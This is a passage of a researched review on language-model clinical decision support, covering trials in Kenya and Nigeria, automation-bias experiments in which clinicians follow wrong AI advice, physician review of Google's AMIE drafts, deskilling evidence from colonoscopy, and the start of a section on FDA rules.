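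Even then, clinicians left many warnings unresolved. During the rollout in early 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic and ran it invisibly for the others for comparison. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one unresolved red warning. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed each of them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of such visits fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% among the rest.

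Any benefit in this study must therefore be attributed to the software and the campaign together. The campaign also gave the officer a reason to accept advice whether or not it was right, because the employer was tracking unresolved warnings. Korom and colleagues had reviewed the red warnings and found them generally good, so more acceptance probably helped in this case. With a worse model, the same incentive would lead officers to accept more bad advice.

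### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the results for the main period, after the first month. The error rates are approximate because they were calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits it took to prevent one error.

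| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error prevented | Error rate, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 | 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 | 34% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 | 57% and 49% |

The panel of physicians judged that about half of the visits with the tool still contained a treatment error. They found one in 34% of visits where the last check of the treatment was green, or would have been green for clinicians who could not see it, compared with 68% for red. The colours were therefore informative, but an officer who read green as approval would often have been wrong.

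The panel judged care only from the notes, which is a problem because the tool prompts officers to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If two officers both tell a mother when to bring her child back but only one records it, the other appears to have made an error. Longer notes could explain part of the improvement, especially in history-taking, where errors fell most. They explain less of the fall in wrong medications.

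The physicians also agreed with each other only moderately. When two rated the same treatment on a five-point scale, their ratings differed by at most one point in 67% of cases. This disagreement makes every error rate less certain, but it affects both groups, so it would not by itself produce a difference between them.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis and the writing, and several authors were its employees.

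Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to whether treatment was right. Those who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they came for.

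### The randomised trial

A second team, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), tested AI Consult in a trial designed to measure patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer could apply what they learned from the tool to patients they treated without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 in the main analysis.

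The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

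| Result | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Antibiotic prescribed for patients with a fever | 76% | 79% |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Median patient satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |

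None of the differences in health or treatment in the table was significant, but the family physicians preferred the notes written with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, these notes had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness.

Plans looked better, but Agweyu and colleagues found no improvement in specific decisions about the use of antibiotics and malaria drugs or the treatment of high blood pressure, diabetes and malnutrition. The check could have missed a modest effect because some of these groups were small. For example, only 315 patients had a fever high enough for the antibiotic comparison. Alternatively, officers may have made similar decisions but recorded them more fully.

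The trial was more independent than the earlier study. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis, though OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

### How 2.2% against 2.0% became a 23% reduction

The raw counts show slightly more treatment failures with the tool than without it. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, a report by the broadcaster NPR, gives a more favourable figure, a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

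The 23% comes from the trial's adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. The odds of failure are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one. These odds were 102/4,591 with the tool and 94/4,560 without it, so the raw odds ratio was about 1.08. Because failures were rare, odds and risks are almost the same here, so 1.08 means about 8% more failures with the tool and 0.77 means about 23% fewer.

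The adjusted figure comes from a model that estimates the tool's effect while allowing each clinic and clinical officer a different usual rate of failure. The adjustment matters because the two groups differed in their mix of patients and clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman regardless of the tool, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

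An uneven mix created an apparent benefit in the sepsis example with two wards. It can also hide a real benefit, as it does at these two invented clinics, where failures are a quarter less common with the tool.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 84 of 2,800 (3.0%) | 48 of 1,200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,200 (0.75%) | 28 of 2,800 (1.0%) |
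| Both clinics together | 93 of 4,000 (2.3%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why their raw and adjusted figures differ. The most likely reason is uneven numbers at the clinics, though differences between individual officers may also have contributed. The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares like with like, but it depends heavily on the statistical model.

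Neither figure shows that the tool worked. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### Too few failures to tell

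Before the trial, the researchers calculated that about 9,000 patients would give them an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which was a very large effect to hope for. Detecting a fall half as big, from 2% to 1.5%, would have taken more than four times as many patients, or roughly 40,000, because the number a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect size.

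Serious events are even rarer. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take a trial of about 139,000 people, and the researchers decided not to extend theirs. They estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, and conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

As with earlier reminders, a real improvement in care may hardly change patient outcomes, because many patients would have recovered anyway. Co-author Alastair Denniston makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

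A 14-day limit also misses the benefit of some of the most valuable diagnoses. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, he might well have recovered from his cold within two weeks, and a trial would have counted the visit as a success.

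The trial took place at clinics that already audited their care, so they had less room to improve than other clinics might. GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the results appeared in June 2026, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better. They cite two other randomised trials from 2026, but both tested chatbots, including one for moving patients from primary care to a specialist. This trial is still the main evidence on whether patients' health improves when a language model checks clinicians' plans.

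### Whether the advice was safe, and whether officers took it

The trial recorded 33 serious events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms but provides little evidence about rare ones. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the lack of a difference does not establish that care with the tool is as safe as care without it.

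The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert. They rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the officer's decision justified in 28.4%.

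If the physicians were right, officers erred mostly by rejecting good advice, not by accepting bad advice, which would also help explain the lack of benefit to patients. But officers may have had reasons missing from the notes. A patient may have refused a test, been unable to pay for it, or looked much better than the recorded temperature suggested. Reviewers who see only the record tend to agree with a model that was given only the same record.

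### A physician who examined the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, reports a trial with 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each patient first saw a community health worker, who wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model and then revised it. A physician at the clinic next examined and treated the patient independently, so neither version of the plan affected treatment. The physician later compared the two versions without being told which was which.

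In response to the comments, the health workers changed the tests in 33% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. After 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care.

The physicians saw little improvement in the revised plans. Abaluck and colleagues compared plans only for the later patients, because a software fault had at first always shown the original plan before the revised one. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced this by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The share of plans that lacked a necessary drug fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38.3%. Useless tests increased from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

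Three academic physicians then reviewed 59 of the cases from the records alone, with two of them reading each case. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The physicians who had examined these patients saw no significant improvement in the revised plans. The researchers had picked these cases because the treating physicians saw serious problems or a large change between versions, so the size of the gap may differ for other patients.

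Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model's comments had changed the plan. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have judged, after talking to the patients, that more aggressive treatment would not last or would not solve the problem that had brought them in. It is unclear from the study which explanation is right, but it shows that someone reading the notes can judge the same advice differently from the doctor who saw the patient. The better ratings in Kenya all came from people who read the notes.

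As a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers offered laboratory tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms. They then compared the results with the tests each plan had called for.

| Share of patients | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in the health worker's original plan | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Test in the revised plan | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
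| Test in the physician's plan | 24.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Abnormal result | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |

The model's comments had mixed effects on testing. They led the health workers to drop about 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, an improvement, since they had ordered far too many. The health workers also added 15 urine tests and 27 anaemia tests, but only one of each was positive. Testing more people for anaemia made sense because both the health workers and the physicians missed most cases, but the new tests mostly went to the wrong patients. The extra urine tests may still have been worthwhile, since they cost only about 50 cents each.

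In one case, the model gave a health worker sound advice to make sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The error arose when the health worker acted on this advice by deleting the test, which would have been positive, and keeping the drug.

The most direct evidence on how well the health workers screened the model's suggestions is which ones they followed. The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient, and Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort them by whether following each one would bring the plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have done so, 35% would have moved the plan further away, and the rest were unclear. The health workers followed 37% of the suggestions in the first group and 34% of those in the second, so they hardly distinguished between them.

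This measures agreement with the physician's plan, so some departures from it may have been improvements. The health workers also said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, so they may have lacked the knowledge to tell good suggestions from bad ones. More experienced clinicians might do better, and so might the same health workers if they had to face the consequences of their plans.

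Poor information explains only part of the problem. Abaluck and colleagues reran the model with the physician's account of the symptoms and examination instead of the health worker's. Its advice on tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

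## How well clinicians catch wrong advice

The health workers in Kano followed a language model's bad suggestions almost as often as its good ones. To see whether physicians do better, researchers have mostly given them deliberately wrong advice.

### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose a program proposes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for the 74-year-old woman, at a dose lowered for her kidneys. Nothing in the proposal is false, but it leaves out her warfarin. To reject it, her doctor has to suspect that something is missing. The doctor then needs time to check the facts, such as whether she still takes warfarin, and enough knowledge of pharmacology to recognize that the two drugs interact. The doctor must also be free to refuse, which is harder if the clinic tracks rejections or if refusing means writing the whole prescription from scratch.

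The wrong drug reaches the patient if any of these steps fails. In an invented example, the doctor suspects a problem in 80% of faulty proposals, can judge 90% of the ones she suspects, has time to check 90% of the ones she can judge, and refuses 95% of the ones she checks. Together, these steps stop only 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 62%, of the faulty proposals.

Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. The participants were not doctors, but busy doctors with patients waiting have at least as much reason to save effort.

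A doctor who makes a plan before reading the program's can notice problems more easily. If the doctor has already written down another antibiotic and an INR test in four days, the program's plan differs in two places, and the missing test is as easy to see as the wrong drug. The doctor doesn't have to suspect a problem to notice either difference. But this takes longer than reading a finished plan, and it works only if the doctor can make a reasonable plan unaided. It also doesn't reveal a mistake that appears in both plans.

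### When review makes things better or worse

Reviewers can reject sound proposals as well as faulty ones. In another invented example, 5% of a program's proposals are wrong. Reviewers catch and correct 60% of those, but they also replace 3% of the sound proposals with something worse. The final error rate is:

0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 4.85%

Review has barely helped. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewers corrected 30 but spoiled about 28. In general, if a share *e* of proposals is wrong, and reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoil a share *w* of the sound ones, review reduces the number of errors only if:

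*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

When 5% of proposals are wrong, there are 19 sound proposals for every wrong one. Review therefore reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers are more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong proposal as to spoil a sound one. In the example, they are 20 times as likely.

The same reviewers would have quite different effects on other programs.

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Share wrong after the same review |
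|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% |
| 5% | 4.85% |
| 1% | 3.37% |

Doctors who review the programs' plans halve the errors of the less accurate program but more than triple those of the more accurate one. A hospital that buys more accurate software therefore can't assume that a doctor's approval still adds safety, unless its doctors also become less likely to change sound plans for the worse.

However, counting all errors equally can underestimate the benefit of review. Suppose a faulty proposal that reaches the patient does ten times as much harm as wrongly replacing a sound one. In the 5% example, review then cuts total harm by more than half, because it prevents serious errors while adding minor ones. A hospital would need to know how severe both kinds of error are, but few studies measure even how often both occur.

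### Heart tracings and mammograms

ECG machines have long printed a computer's interpretation alongside the heart tracing. In 2003 Tsai and colleagues found that wrong computer interpretations led doctors to misread the tracings. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites this as an example of clinicians accepting a machine's guidance and no longer looking for evidence. It adds that the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine reports a normal result. It also says that people are most likely to miss errors when the system is usually reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over.

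*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a Swedish study of primary care, examined 988 patients in whom the software had diagnosed one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong in 89 of them. Physicians left the error uncorrected in 36 of those cases, so they caught at most 60%. Twelve patients then received drugs that slow clotting, such as warfarin, without needing them. *Black Box Warning* summarises another study, in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of false readings of atrial fibrillation.

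Both studies looked at the software's wrong diagnoses. They don't show how often doctors overruled correct ones, so we can't tell whether their review made diagnoses more accurate overall.

In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on automation bias in clinical decision support. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they found that wrong advice led people into errors of commission, and that the effect depended on how the system presented its advice and how much effort users put into checking it. They proposed measuring how often people who were right at first switch to the system's wrong answer, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains. This separates the effect of the advice from mistakes people would have made anyway. In the studies by McKibbon and others, some literature searches turned right answers into wrong ones, which would count as the same kind of harm.

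Dratsch and colleagues measured a very large effect in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion* describes their study, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

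| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists from wrong suggestions. The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that checked its staff only in those cases would have seen almost no difference between them. These figures compare performance with wrong suggestions to performance with right ones, rather than to unaided reading, so the gap includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice.

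People also follow wrong advice from other people. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written entirely by humans, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice made the physicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. A doctor who asks a colleague therefore runs a similar risk, but an AI can give the same wrong answer to thousands of doctors.

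### Whether explanations help

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI model's recommendations helps clinicians spot bad advice. They gave clinicians written cases with recommendations from the model, some of them deliberately biased. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. Such explanations usually mark the parts of an image that influenced the model most, which does not tell a doctor whether the model's conclusion is right.

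Explanations may add little even when the advice is mostly good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI system's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which areas of the scan had influenced those predictions. The additional 0.8-point increase could easily be due to chance.

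Language models can explain their advice fluently even when it is wrong. In an experiment on skin conditions, reported by Digital Health Insights, explanations often made people more confident in their answers whether or not the AI was right. Trained clinicians resisted bad explanations much better than other participants did.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

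| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the top diagnosis | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

In each range, one figure is for wrong diagnoses with correct explanations and the other is for wrong diagnoses with incorrect explanations. For the ranked list, both figures are based only on the top diagnosis.

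Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column does not support this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a single diagnosis. Part of the reasoning group's advantage came from the model being right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where the advice was equally good in all three formats, the reasoning had no significant benefit. This smaller comparison left out the cases in which the formats made the most difference, so it doesn't rule out a real effect.

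The ranked-list result is also surprising, because a list of alternatives might seem likely to raise doubt. Perhaps the radiologists took the list's length and order as a sign that the model had already considered the alternatives. But the model gave a wrong diagnosis in only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, so a few persuasive mistakes could have strongly affected the results.

Explanations probably help most when a doctor can check them quickly. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than working it out. A doctor can check "Half the usual dose because her kidney function was 28 on Monday" by looking up Monday's result. "This antibiotic is generally well tolerated in older women" sounds just as reasonable but can't be checked as quickly.

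### Physicians trained to check a language model

Training might also help doctors resist wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. In the trial, which ran from June to August 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

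Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with error-free advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

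If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points, a larger drop than the average across all cases. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so we don't know how much worse physicians did with the flawed advice than they would have done alone. The trial also doesn't show that the training failed, because everyone had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done worse.

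*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), from the same group, reports a trial of a warning signal with 72 trained physicians. The advice this time came from ChatGPT-5.1, and it again contained errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

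This is one of the more promising remedies, because it shows the doctor which recommendations need attention. It may work less well in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors deliberately, which gave other models a good chance of spotting them. When a model makes its own mistake, perhaps because a guideline is out of date or the notes omit the patient's warfarin, the other models may well make the same mistake and show a green light.

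There is much less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which patients talked to a chatbot that prepared a report for a specialist. The researchers compared notes written by specialists who received the reports with notes by those who did not, and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the model's assessments, but the result is equally consistent with physicians hardly reading the reports, or agreeing with them anyway.

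### Refusing good advice

Research on automation uses "misuse" for relying on a machine too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little. Disuse is harder to see, because when a doctor rejects good advice and the patient does badly, the case looks like an ordinary mistake by the doctor.

Some clinicians rely on advice too little. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts its results with those of a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice but mostly relied on their own judgment. In the paper's own later pilot study, whose participants were mainly nurses, clinicians trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. Specialists can quickly form their own opinion of familiar images, while someone reading about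 an unfamiliar problem may have little besides the advice to rely on. In Kenya, the family physicians who reviewed the red alerts thought officers had mostly erred by rejecting good advice.

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted a wrong output from OpenAI's o3 model in 49 cases and distrusted a correct one in only five. These counts depend partly on how often the model was wrong, so they can't show whether trusting wrong outputs or distrusting correct ones would matter more with another model.

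Warning doctors about faulty advice can help them catch it but also lead them to reject more sound advice. In the invented example, suppose a hospital repeatedly warns its doctors that the software makes mistakes. They now catch 80% of faulty proposals instead of 60%, but wrongly override 8% of sound ones instead of 3%. The final error rate rises from 4.85% to 8.6%, even though the hospital would receive fewer reports of patients harmed by bad software advice.

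Lyell and colleagues point out in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that people check highly accurate software less, so they miss more of its remaining errors. They report that attempts to counter this, including training, reminders to check and letting people see the system fail, had achieved little by 2017. Some people in the experiments opened the information that showed the advice was wrong and still followed the advice.

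A useful remedy therefore has to help clinicians tell good advice from bad, because making them more or less trusting in general only replaces one kind of error with another. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, poor recommendations swayed doctors about as much as good ones, which suggests how difficult it can be to tell them apart.

### Judging first

One way to keep doctors' judgment independent is to ask them to commit to an answer before they see the software's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. The effect was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a language model's explanation.

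Deferring is not always a mistake, however. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues split 70 American physicians into two groups, using the same six diagnostic cases and scoring as the first trial with GPT-4. Both groups used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the program's analysis before answering. The other answered first, pasted their answers into the program, and could then revise them. In both groups the program compared its own analysis with the physician's and criticised each.

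Physicians who saw the model's analysis before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

This doesn't contradict the Columbia finding. The model alone averaged 87% on these cases, so physicians who deferred to it usually did better. The advice contained no planted errors, so the trial could not show whether it is better to judge a case before or after seeing bad advice. It does show that physicians who judge first may benefit less from good advice.

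Because the second group answered twice, the trial also shows how the advice changed each answer. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The advice improved about four answers for each one it made worse, which is a good ratio unless the 12 included the most dangerous mistakes. The researchers did not assess how much the changes could have harmed patients. One of the researchers is Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

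The physician's answers also influenced the model. Its list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of sampled cases when it worked first, but in 48% when it had the physician's answers, even though it was told to analyse the case independently. A doctor who had missed the woman's kidney infection might then get a "second opinion" that repeats the mistake, and feel more certain of it. Developers could prevent this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answers.

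### A physician's signature before the plan is released

Some developers leave the whole consultation to the software and ask a doctor to approve the result. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with a version of AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations:

1. The system questions the patient by text message. It must not give a diagnosis or advice, and a second program checks each reply for them.
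2. It writes a note with the patient's account, the findings, the possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A primary care physician reads the note beside the full conversation and edits any part of it.
4. The physician either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, half of them with conditions that British guidance does not expect physician assistants to handle alone. Each scenario also went to an early-career physician and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Both worked under the same restrictions and wrote the same documents. The reviewing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know who or what had written each draft. Other physicians then rated the original and edited drafts.

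| Share of scenarios | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Edits improved the list of diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

Reviewers' edits to AMIE's drafts improved the diagnoses in four scenarios and worsened them in 13. This is roughly what one would expect, because reviewers had more to correct in the weaker drafts, whereas in AMIE's they more often changed something that was already good. The pattern was less marked for treatment plans, but editing those did not significantly improve them either.

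Some of the physicians' edits to AMIE's drafts were useful, such as adding urgent referrals and correcting details that the system had made up. Many others shortened its long notes or removed the reasons for a diagnosis. A rater who wants a complete record may mark this down, although the next doctor to read the note might prefer the shorter version. In one scenario, AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer could not have discovered this from the note alone, but the full conversation was on the same screen.

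The raters judged the physician's final decision favourably in only half of AMIE's scenarios. In interviews, reviewers complained that they could not send patients for more urgent care as flexibly as they wanted or contact them directly. When they noticed that a question was missing, they had no quick way to ask it.

Reviewing took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, but they found it mentally demanding. They were also reviewing for a study, with actors as patients. A physician who approves 93% of drafts day after day may read the later ones less carefully. Nearly all the researchers worked for Google. They did not plant errors in the drafts, so the trial cannot show what share of dangerous plans physician review would stop.

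### Whether the skill survives

All these ways of reviewing advice depend on doctors being able to do the work themselves. If doctors gradually lost that ability by relying on a system to do the work, which is called deskilling, they would also become worse at reviewing its advice.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen help doctors find more of them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it. They compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it in late 2021.

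Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 for this difference of 6 percentage points. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The result attracted wide attention because these doctors were experienced.

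A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the drop. Detection could also fall because the centres became busier, or because the later patients were healthier in ways that age and sex do not capture. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A stronger study would follow similar centres without AI over the same months, since a fall in detection there too would point to another cause.

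According to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, the study covered only September 2021 to March 2022. That is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something and searched less actively when it was off. Patients would be harmed either way, but if the cause was habit, doctors might start searching actively again after a few weeks without AI. To find out, researchers would have to keep measuring doctors' performance after they stopped using it.

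By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal about colonoscopy with computer-aided detection. Doctors could plausibly learn from the software's marks, as the doctors in Leeds seem to have learned from their program's feedback. Whether they learn or lose skill may depend on whether they search the screen themselves and compare their findings with the software's marks, or wait for a mark to appear.

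Finding a growth on a screen is also a narrower skill than planning treatment. No comparable study has yet shown that doctors who approve treatment plans for months become worse at writing them. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that treats deskilling as a long-term risk, because growing reliance on these systems could slowly reduce doctors' opportunities to practise.

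Even less is known about trainees who use these tools from the start. A trainee who always begins with a finished plan may never acquire the skill that the Polish doctors could at least recover. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students and notes that research on automation bias at this stage is still limited. Trainee family doctors in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, said that having few colleagues nearby made language models more useful but also made it more tempting to accept suggestions without checking them. Some thought that younger doctors were at greater risk, but interviews can't show whether this is true.

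The mammogram experiment gives some reason for concern, since inexperienced radiologists corrected far fewer of the wrongly labelled cases than very experienced ones did. But the experienced radiologists may have learned by reading thousands of images without AI. No study has yet followed doctors who used language models throughout their training and tested them years later on cases where the advice is wrong or missing. Until one does, training programmes could have residents write their own plan for some patients before they open the software's. A resident treating the 74-year-old woman would then have to think through her kidneys, the warfarin and the old rash at least once without help.

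## Rules and liability for relying on a recommendation, 2016 to 2026

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it in the United States without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law exempts this software because clinicians have a chance to check its recommendations, but clinicians often miss wrong advice, even when the software explains its reasons.

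### The four criteria

The agency's guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how it reads the Act. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
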